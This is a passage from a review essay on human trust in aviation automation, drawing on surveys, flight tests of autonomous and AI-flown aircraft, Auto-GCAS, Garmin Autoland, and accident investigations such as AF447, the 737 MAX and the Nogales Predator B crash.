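Most published figures on passengers' views come from organisations that represent pilots or transport workers and oppose smaller crews. The Australian and International Pilots Association's *Passengers reject single-pilot flights* describes a poll in which 89 percent of Australians said they would feel less safe with a single pilot in the cockpit than with at least two. Petersen (2023) reported the same poll that November in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?*. Flying's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations* covers an International Transport Workers' Federation survey in which 76 percent were uncomfortable with flying on a plane with no pilot on board. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a survey in which nearly 80 percent of US adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe.

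These figures don't show that more people object to one pilot than to none, because the surveys put different questions to different people. Australian respondents were also comparing one pilot with two, so someone who considers both very safe could still truthfully answer "less safe". Asking people whether they would fly at a given price, after showing them the aircraft's safety record, would better indicate what passengers might do, but airlines don't yet sell such flights, so nobody can check the answers against bookings.

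### What designers say

Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues held a 25-minute workshop with 20 engineers, managers, human factors specialists and others who were building digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports in the European project JARVIS. Participants had three minutes to list their "major questions, unclarities and concerns" about teaming between their system and its operator, then three more to write down at least three challenges that their teams had reported. They then split into three groups, each of which discussed one assistant for ten minutes. The group that collected the most challenges won a badge.

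The researchers sorted 103 statements into 13 topics. Human-centred design came first with 15 mentions and trust second with 11. The designers wanted to know how to instil, repair and measure trust. The counts are a rough guide to their priorities, since the badge rewarded quantity and all the participants worked on the same project.

One participant said developers should focus on getting operators to trust the system rather than on transparency. This would be a mistake if operators' trust rose but the system's accuracy didn't. Another participant asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" The designers described their current products as clever tools that deliver information, and considered them several steps away from being teammates. The most useful research for such tools may be the older work on alerts and decision aids, in which the person still makes every decision.

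### Why the measures disagree

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people said they trusted automation and how much they depended on it. The correlation across people was quite low on average, so a survey of pilots' trust is a poor guide to which of them will over-rely on automation.

Trust is only one influence on operators' behaviour. Lee and See note that operators may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also matter. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the system. Task difficulty can lead an expert to reject good advice when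 the task is easy, or a novice to accept doubtful advice when it is hard.

Pilots' use of a system can reflect rules as well as trust. For *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots reported occasions when two sources in the cockpit had disagreed. Typically, a certified instrument showed one thing about the weather and an uncertified tablet app showed another. Most of the pilots trusted the certified system and acted on it. They gave trust as a reason, but also said that their training required them to use that system and that it indicated the more dangerous situation. For those other reasons, a pilot who preferred the app might also have acted on the certified system.

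Pilots can accept advice without relying on it. If the computer recommends the landing pad the pilot had already chosen, the pilot will accept the recommendation whether or not they trust the computer. An experimenter who counts every agreement as reliance will overestimate reliance most among skilled pilots, because they more often reach the right answer by themselves.

Different trust questionnaires can also give different results. Scielzo and Lin found a correlation of 0.59 between the ratings participants entered during missions and a longer questionnaire they filled in afterwards. The longer questionnaire also correlated with how often participants followed the advice (0.48) and how accurately they identified targets (0.41). The ratings entered in flight had no significant correlation with either, which is odd because bad advice had strongly affected the ratings, how often participants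 followed the advice, and their accuracy. Participants knew how the mission had gone when they filled in the longer questionnaire, so success may have raised their trust instead of the other way round.

A single scale from low to high trust may also fail to capture distrust. The National Academies cite evidence that distrust is related to trust but separate from it. A pilot might be confident that a wingman will hold formation but also suspect that it would abandon them to complete its mission. A rating of 3 out of 5 could mean that the pilot both strongly trusts and strongly distrusts the wingman, or that the pilot has no opinion yet.

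Physiological signals may reflect something other than trust. Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after each message about a decision with their heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but only about 7 percent of a standard deviation. The simulator's metal shell also blocked much of the wireless data. Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because learning that they had attacked a decoy may affect a pilot's heart rate whatever they think of the system that recommended the attack.

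Experimenters could avoid some of these problems by having pilots commit to a choice before they see the machine's advice. They could then record whether each change of mind was from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This would distinguish the random pilot in the illustration from the selective one, even though both accept about 80 recommendations in 100. The method takes too long for most decisions in flight, but it is practical in a simulator.

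## Flight tests and aircraft in service

Test flights and service records can show how people behave when they risk their lives by leaving a task to a machine, which they don't do in a simulator. But nobody can repeat a real emergency with and without the machine, and companies and air forces decide which results to publish.

### Trust and intervention in an optionally piloted aircraft

Ribbit, a Canadian company, is developing software that could fly cargo to remote places. It installed the software in a Quad City Challenger 2, a small two-seat aeroplane, so that the aircraft can fly with or without a pilot aboard. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023, in which the software taxied, took off, cruised and landed. The crews flew in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds. A safety pilot on board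 could switch off the software and take the stick, and a remote pilot could take over from a ground station.

Two test pilots and three flight-test engineers rated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. This threshold rises with risk and difficulty, and a person intervenes when it exceeds their trust. For example, a pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 might leave the software alone in cruise, where the threshold is 0.5, but take over during a landing, where it is 0.8. An observer who saw only the takeover might wrongly conclude that the pilot had lost trust.

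| Phase of flight | Threshold for leaving the software in control | What the crews did or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Pilots sometimes took over out of impatience |
| Take-off | Rose with speed, then fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Fairly stable | Trust rose slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
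| Landing | Rose fastest and reached the highest level | Crews reported the greatest difficulty, then relaxed once they were off the runway |

The software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot, so pilots who were there to test something else took over during taxiing to reach the runway sooner. These takeovers had little to do with safety, and the engineers thought the system was working as designed. A company that counted every takeover as a sign of distrust would misread them, and might try to reassure pilots who only wanted the aircraft to taxi faster.

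Pilots also wanted to keep control of some tasks that the software could do better. For example, test crews rock an aircraft back and forth at increasing frequencies to measure how it responds. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software could control the aircraft more precisely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sense of control and the physical stress of a rollercoaster-like ride explain this. A desktop simulator would probably not have shown the effect because it doesn't move the pilot.

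The ratings are weak evidence because the five participants worked them out after the flights, from cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's movements. They treated takeovers and cautious body language as signs of low trust, so the data can't test whether low trust leads to takeovers. The paper shows curves only for sample sequences, and five of its seven authors worked for Ribbit.

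The videos of the pilots' hands are more useful because they show what the pilots did at the time and don't depend on memory. Researchers could have independent observers code hand positions on many flights, then compare them with ratings that pilots give in the air. Even so, a pilot might keep a hand near the switch because of a safety rule rather than doubt about the software.

### How an F-16 decides to take control

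Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up, or because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain and made them pass out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond to it by steering the wrong way.

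The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an aircraft when it predicts a crash into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software makes this prediction from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot can override it at any time.

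Deciding when to begin is harder than flying the manoeuvre. A fixed height won't work, because the height an aircraft loses in a pull-up depends on its speed and the angle of its dive. If the aircraft follows part of a circle, the loss is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ a

Here v is the speed, γ is the dive angle and a is the acceleration that bends the path upward, about 40 metres per second squared in a pull of this strength. In a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 134 metres of height at 200 metres per second and about 300 metres at 300 metres per second. An alarm set at 300 metres would be barely early enough for the faster aircraft, and would interrupt the slower one while its pilot still had plenty of room. The formula leaves out the time needed to roll the wings level.

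The designers used time instead of height to decide when a recovery should start. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The results showed how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance.

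The nuisance budget is the time between the moment pilots stop objecting to a takeover and the last moment at which the strongest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If the budget is 1.5 seconds, the software can take over at any point in that time without annoying the pilots or letting the aircraft hit the ground. Errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position use up part of the budget.

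The system has three design principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and might do so if it interrupted them in low-level combat training. It could not save anyone when switched off, so the designers accepted that it might miss a few crashes so that pilots would leave it on.

The display also warns the pilot before the system takes control. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move toward each other as the aircraft approaches a possible collision, and meet when the system is about to act. The chevrons communicate the system's intent without words, but they don't help a pilot who has passed out.

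### How pilots came to accept it

Air University quotes Joseph Lyons, who led the research on pilots' trust in the system, as saying that pilots "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft. He and his colleagues surveyed test pilots and interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each.

The system's ability to avoid false alarms influenced these pilots' trust most. They accepted it much more readily once they no longer feared that it would interfere with their flying. They also valued its reliability in tests and the warning from the chevrons. They valued the manoeuvre because it was the same wings-level pull they had learned to use for recovery in training. A pilot can immediately recognise a familiar manoeuvre as a rescue but might mistake an unfamiliar one for a malfunction.

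These interviews give the pilots' reasons but don't measure how much their trust rose. Test pilots had also seen the system work many times, while a squadron pilot may fly for years without it activating. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) extended the research to Air Force F-16 pilots in general, using semi-structured interviews in the study's first year.

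Pilots can also trust a safety system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, or use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse, since they show how close the aircraft can get to the ground before the computer intervenes. The designers assumed that pilots would fly just as they had before.

The US Navy and Marine Corps have been developing their own versions of Auto-GCAS. The Marines' older F/A-18s have different flight controls from the F-16, so developers could not simply copy the F-16 software. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that one squadron made 32 flights to test how the new system handled dives, and another made 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations. Aviation Week's later article *U.S. Navy Set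 To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing the system on its newer jets as well.

### Counting the aircraft saved

In 2022, the US Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist was still citing that count in November 2025. Other published totals are lower. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the counts of 12 and 11 F-16s may come from different years. The pilot counts are higher than the aircraft counts because some F-16s have two seats.

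Some of these saves are convincing without statistics. In one, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 headed for the ground. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled harder. A head-up display recording shows the sequence. It is hard to see how an unconscious pilot would have survived without the system.

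Saves involving disorientation, the most common cause, are harder to judge. A disoriented pilot might have noticed the ground a second later and recovered, so the total depends partly on judgments about whether the aircraft would have crashed. It also leaves out any crashes that occurred because pilots relied on the system and flew lower.

A comparison of crash rates would include both effects, but crashes are so rare that the comparison would take many years of flying. Suppose a fleet has five ground collisions in the million flight hours before it gets the system and one in the million hours after. If the system made no difference, each of the six crashes would be equally likely to fall in either period, and five or more would fall in the first period about 11 percent of the time (7 chances in 64). Training, missions and aircraft also change over many years, so even a larger drop might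 have another cause.

The research laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, a design estimate based on past accidents. Test results give this estimate some support. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights, with no failures.

The largest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with *n* successes and no failures is the value of p for which

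(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 1,670 pull-ups, p is about 0.18 percent, or one failure in 560. This is a strong result for a safety system, but the calculation treats each pull-up as an independent trial in conditions like those in service. The crews made about 16 pull-ups per flight, so many took place in the same aircraft and weather. The tests might never have triggered a fault that appears only when the terrain map contains an error.

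### Fighters flown by AI

Auto-GCAS controls an F-16 for a few seconds, but AI agents have flown a modified F-16 through whole dogfights. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop these agents and find out whether pilots would trust them.

To measure trust in flight, researchers used an L-29, a two-seat training jet. The pilot they were studying sat in the back and worked on a separate battle-management task. A safety pilot in the front followed the software's steering commands, which gave the pilot in the back the impression that the AI was flying. The setup was close to a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that the software made the decisions. The researchers recorded the pilot's physiological responses and how much time the pilot spent looking outside to check the manoeuvres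 instead of working on the task.

Real accelerations make a flight test more realistic than a laboratory study of gaze, but they also affect the pilot's heart rate, regardless of what the pilot thinks of the software. Gaze is as ambiguous a sign of trust in flight as it is in the laboratory.

In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. This shows that the agents could complete these manoeuvres within the test's safety rules. It is weaker evidence about trust, because test pilots agree beforehand on when they will intervene.

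Despite its title, MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026) describes a later flight in which an AI agent in the X-62A evaded a simulated missile while the two pilots kept their hands clear of the stick. MiGFlug sells flights in fighter jets, so its article is weak evidence for the details. The pilots may have had instructions to keep their hands off the stick, so doing so may mean something different here than it did in Ribbit's aeroplane.

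### Uncrewed wingmen in late 2026

A pilot aboard an X-62A can take over the controls, but a pilot working with an uncrewed wingman can only send it another order. The US Air Force has two uncrewed wingman designs in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 in their test versions). It hopes to put them into service around the end of the decade. ExecutiveGov reports a goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all.

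According to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The pilot gave broad tactical orders, including some simulated combat tasks, and the drone's software determined how to carry them out. Crewed fighters had flown alongside both types of drone that summer but had not controlled them.

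In one earlier test, reported by Airforce Technology, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone in the air for three and a half hours. This tested the radio links and the tablet, but the pilot did not have to fly at the same time. In the October flight the pilot was in the air, but there was only one pilot, one drone and no real enemy. The Air Force called the flight a demonstration, and its announcement did not report how often the pilot had to correct the drone or how busy the pilot was.

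At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said that operators in general already faced an overwhelming cognitive load and that drone wingmen could add to it. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants complex systems to have simple interfaces, as phones do, so that a pilot in the middle of a fight has only fairly simple decisions to make.

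A phone is an imperfect model for a wingman display, because a phone's owner can usually tell when it has done the wrong thing and try again. A simple wingman display could hide mistakes by leaving out the reasons, as the shortened message in the air taxi did.

### When a surprising action is correct

Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, thinks pilots will have to change how they respond to surprises. In ordinary aircraft, unexpected behaviour usually means a malfunction, and crews have procedures for it. An agent that finds its own solutions may do something "both correct and unexpected", in his words. A pilot who stops every surprising action would lose much of the agent's benefit.

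Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes a simple test in which the two were hard to tell apart. On the first live flight of the programme's shared autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed, stay inside an area on a map, and decide for itself which way to turn at the boundary. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a collision. The test had an expert on call and other controlled conditions that a combat pilot won't have.

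Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft with the same control software. Air Combat Command has drafted manuals for flying the new drones, but Search, who has reviewed them, says that no guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". He thinks the people who fight, rather than senior commanders, should decide what guidance is useful. He also rejects a general instruction to expect the unexpected because it is too vague to help anyone.

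The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A person hardly notices if one corner of a rectangular patrol area becomes unavailable, but an agent trained on rectangles may have many more possible routes and might cut across the corner to cover more ground. An agent trained to support troops within a rectangular area might switch more easily to a bombing mission in another rectangle than to supporting troops in an oddly shaped area, whereas a human pilot would find the change of mission much harder than the change of shape.

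Search recommends that the manual state these risks as probabilities. Simulations could map how reliable an agent is at each task. Operators would then have to consider whether the day's sensor data and conditions match those in training. Even a well-trained agent can fail because of a bug in its latest update.

Whether the pilot should intervene depends on how much harm a bad turn would do, as well as how likely the turn is to be bad. Suppose that nine out of ten surprising turns are good, and that overriding a good one wastes a minute. Letting every turn continue is then better on average only if a bad turn does less harm than losing nine minutes would. That may be true of a turn into empty sky, but never of a turn toward another aircraft. Search's decision to override the agent makes sense for this reason, even if he could not be sure at the time that the turn was wrong.

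His proposal also conflicts with Cropsey's wish for faster, simpler decisions, because judging a surprise on its merits takes attention, which the pilot lacks. A workable manual would probably have to make most of the judgements in advance. For example, it could let the wingman make unexpected moves freely inside an empty block of airspace but require approval for any turn that brings the wingman near another aircraft. Search's views are his own, not the Air Force's. No trial has yet compared operators trained with such a manual against others.

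### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Search says he can fly one drone at once if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. The F-22 pilot directed one drone, whereas Trevithick reports that proposals for fighter pilots have ranged from three wingmen to eight.

These numbers mean little unless we know how often each aircraft needs attention. Search gives the example of a fighter pilot who is chasing an enemy at full speed and can send only one command every five minutes. With three wingmen, each would get a new command every 15 minutes on average, and with eight, every 40 minutes. Search proposes rating a task as harder for an agent when it needs commands more often than the operator can give them.

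The same applies to civilian m:N operations. In 2025, US rules still limited a remote pilot to one small drone at a time unless the FAA granted a waiver. Neogi and colleagues expect that one person overseeing several large, fast aircraft would work differently from a pilot or an airline dispatcher, so experience with small drones or airliners may not apply. In NASA's simulator study, each participant managed about 30 aircraft but mostly helped with diversions and did not have to fly any of them.

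The risk of two problems at once rises quickly with the number of aircraft. Suppose each one needs help at random about once every two hours, for five minutes. The chance that at least one other aircraft needs help during an intervention is then

1 − e^(−(N − 1) × 5 ÷ 120)

| Aircraft per operator | Interventions per hour | Chance of a second problem during an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 15% |
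| 10 | 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 10 | 55% |

When operators share aircraft, an aircraft that needs help is less likely to have to wait. If two operators look after ten aircraft each, the operator is already busy about 35 percent of the time when an aircraft needs help. If they share all 20, both are busy only about 20 percent of the time. These figures assume that interventions average five minutes but vary in length. However, an operator who shares aircraft may have to help one that they have not been following, and both operators need to know which of them has taken it.

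These figures are too optimistic for bad weather, when problems are no longer independent and many aircraft need help at once. An operator can also miss a problem that the software doesn't report. To justify a ratio of 1:20, a company would therefore need to publish more than the ratio and the number of accidents. Useful records would include how often operators stepped in, how long each intervention took, and how long other aircraft waited. A low intervention rate could mean that the drones rarely need help or that busy operators fail to give it.

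### The first emergency automatic landing

Garmin's Autoland is designed to land a small aircraft if the pilot can't, with no operator on the ground. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland took control. According to БНТ Новини's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, from Bulgaria's public broadcaster, the system selected a landing site based on distance and runway length. It radioed the control tower that it would make an automatic emergency landing in 19 minutes on runway 30R at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

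The controllers therefore knew the aircraft's goal, its destination and the time they had to clear the runway. But Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* reports that the automatic message also mentioned an incapacitated crew, and this caused confusion about whether the pilots had passed out. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, later said that both pilots had been conscious throughout. They had put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

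Autoland had responded to the loss of pressure, which can make pilots pass out, but its message reported the crew as already incapacitated. It would have been more accurate to report that they might be. The difference matters if the pilots later take over, because controllers who believe that no pilot is flying may not expect the aircraft to leave its announced route.

Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* (2026) says that the pilots let Autoland continue because of the "complexity" of the situation. They relied on the system but may not have trusted it completely, since they watched it and kept the option to intervene. This was also not Autoland's main purpose, and designers who think only of an unconscious pilot might overlook what a conscious one needs to see to supervise the landing.

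There was much less official information than press coverage. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the FAA issued only one statement, on the day of the landing, in which it gave details of the event and said it was investigating. The statement did not establish why the cabin lost pressure. The account of the pilots' condition and choices came from their employer, which had an interest in showing that they had acted properly. The account may still be true, but a cockpit recording or an investigator's interview would be stronger evidence.

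*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real activation of the system by October 2026. One success is very little evidence of reliability, because a system that worked in only half of all emergencies would have an even chance of succeeding in its first. Confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the tests behind its 2020 certification, which could include only failures that somebody thought to test.

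As more aircraft carry Autoland, it will eventually be used in more emergencies, but engineers will learn little from them if only the dramatic successes become public. Garmin and the operators could report every activation, including accidental ones and those that pilots cancelled, to an independent body. Investigators could then compare the outcomes with those of similar emergencies in aircraft without Autoland. They would still have to allow for other differences, because owners who buy the system may also have newer aircraft and better training.

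## Accident investigations

Official investigators can often use flight recorders, maintenance records and interviews to reconstruct, second by second, what a machine did, what it showed the crew and how the crew responded. This provides evidence from emergencies that no experimenter could stage. But investigators study one flight at a time, usually one that went wrong.

### Air France 447: control without an explanation

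Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble started and two co-pilots were at the controls.

At 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone aboard.

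The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot held it up for most of the descent.

An alarm alerted the crew that the autopilot had disconnected, but they received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the computers had detected this. The crew therefore knew that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. The flight director, which displays bars for the pilot to follow, disappeared and returned several times, and its bars sometimes directed the pilot to raise the nose.

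The stall warning was confusing too. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the software rejected the readings the warning relied on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so he could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Neither co-pilot had much attention to spare for working this out. The one flying was also trying to stop the aircraft from rolling from side to side, while the other repeatedly called the captain. The two control sticks in an A330 don't move together, so the other co-pilot couldn't feel that the one flying was pulling back.

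The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, lists the blocked probes, the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed with the procedure for it. It also cites startle and a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. A message naming the airspeed fault might have directed the crew to the right procedure, but only if it had reached the startled pilot within seconds, before he had pulled the nose up very far.

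### The 737 MAX: a function that kept acting

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept acting when it should have stopped. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

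Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's.

After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it with a switch on his control column, but the software could start again five seconds after each correction. He corrected it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

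Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it was operating. An alert meant to show disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on this aircraft. The crew had to search for a checklist while flying, talking to controllers and dealing with airspeed and altitude warnings, none of which indicated that MCAS was moving the tail.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, missing information about MCAS, and assumptions about how pilots would respond. Those assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The pilots were responsible for the flight path, but MCAS could move the tail, and they could not monitor a function they didn't know existed.

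A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before. They switched off the motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. But they didn't record the continuous stall warning or their use of the cutoff switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew didn't know about either. A full log entry could have prevented the accident.

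After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the cutoff procedure. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 nevertheless crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. One of its sensors gave a false reading just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel. Power to the motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

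Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report attributed the accident to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS contributed but said the report should have given more attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. Both accounts can be accurate. A crew that reduced power sooner would have had a better chance, but the procedure was much harder to carry out in this emergency than its written steps suggested.

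### Nogales: the lever that did two jobs

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the Predator B drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 was patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from a console at an airfield, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from a nearly identical console beside the pilot's.

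If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take control from the other. But one lever had different functions on the two consoles:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

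The camera operator usually left the second console's lever in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, the checklist called for the pilot to push that lever forward before transferring control. He didn't consult the checklist or move the lever, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The main display on the second console showed no engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. Another display listed faults without ranking them, and every fault triggered the same tone. He couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen too, though it hadn't. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

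He instead sent the drone onto its lost-link route, a path it flies by itself when it loses contact with the ground. The drone followed the route as designed, but without engine power it kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal. To save its battery, it had shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed controllers its position and altitude. It glided through airspace that nobody had reserved for it and crashed within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

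Saving power preserves a drone's remaining functions, and following a set route gives the crew time to restore a lost link. In this emergency, though, these automatic responses together left the pilot and controllers without a view of the aircraft. The drone also could not restart its engine by itself. More autonomy could have helped if the software had been able to recognise that the engine had been stopped by mistake.

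The probable causes named by the NTSB included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. When the console froze, he first phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp. The manual called for the avionics technician, who was in the control station, to help with the checklist, but the pilot didn't ask for help.

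The organisation had also missed clear warnings. Consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff treated this as routine and restarted the system. Before this flight, they had swapped the main processor boards between the consoles, which might only have moved the fault to the backup. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had stopped the engine of a similar drone in the same way but managed to restart it.

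Only two of the NTSB's 17 recommendations to the border agency were about training pilots. Most addressed equipment, maintenance and supervision. This emphasis seems right, because software can compare two lever positions more reliably than a pilot can remember to in an emergency. After the accident, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the lever positions differed, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge the change.

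The accident is relevant to an operator who hands four working drones to a colleague in order to deal with a problem with a fifth. The colleague has to receive the right settings as well as the right aircraft, and both people need a display that confirms the transfer worked. Saying "you have control", as airline pilots do, would not have corrected the lever's position.

### Flights that pilots rescued

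The 2025 NASA paper by Neogi and colleagues takes its figures on pilots' rescues from the 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*. The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers. They reviewed 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", which are events that an official board investigated although they didn't meet the definition of an accident. All of them involved managing the aircraft's flight path. Their final reports had to be available by July 2009, so the sample includes none of the three airliner accidents above.

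Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 11 of the 20 major incidents (55 percent). NASA's wording suggests that "over 45%" refers to those 11, which would mean at least five cases without a defined procedure. If it refers to all 20, the number is about nine. In either case, pilots sometimes had no procedure to follow, but there are too few incidents to give a reliable rate.

The NASA paper also presents all the incidents as events in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe, while the working group's description of its data says that some of them were. The group adds that boards often chose to investigate an incident because something had failed unexpectedly, which would raise the share of malfunctions in the sample.

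These reports can't provide a reliable success rate for pilots dealing with malfunctions, because boards investigate nearly every serious accident but very few of the flights on which pilots deal with a fault and land normally. Malfunctions were a factor in four of the 26 accidents, or 15 percent. Adding the 11 incidents gives 15 malfunctions, of which pilots apparently survived 11, but the resulting rate of 73 percent is badly misleading. Trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights found malfunctions on about 20 percent of them. Most were presumably minor, but the calculation leaves out nearly all such flights that ended safely.

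In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because its software used readings from an accelerometer that the system had already identified as faulty. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth, although Australian investigators found that the aircraft's manuals gave them no specific information or actions for this failure.

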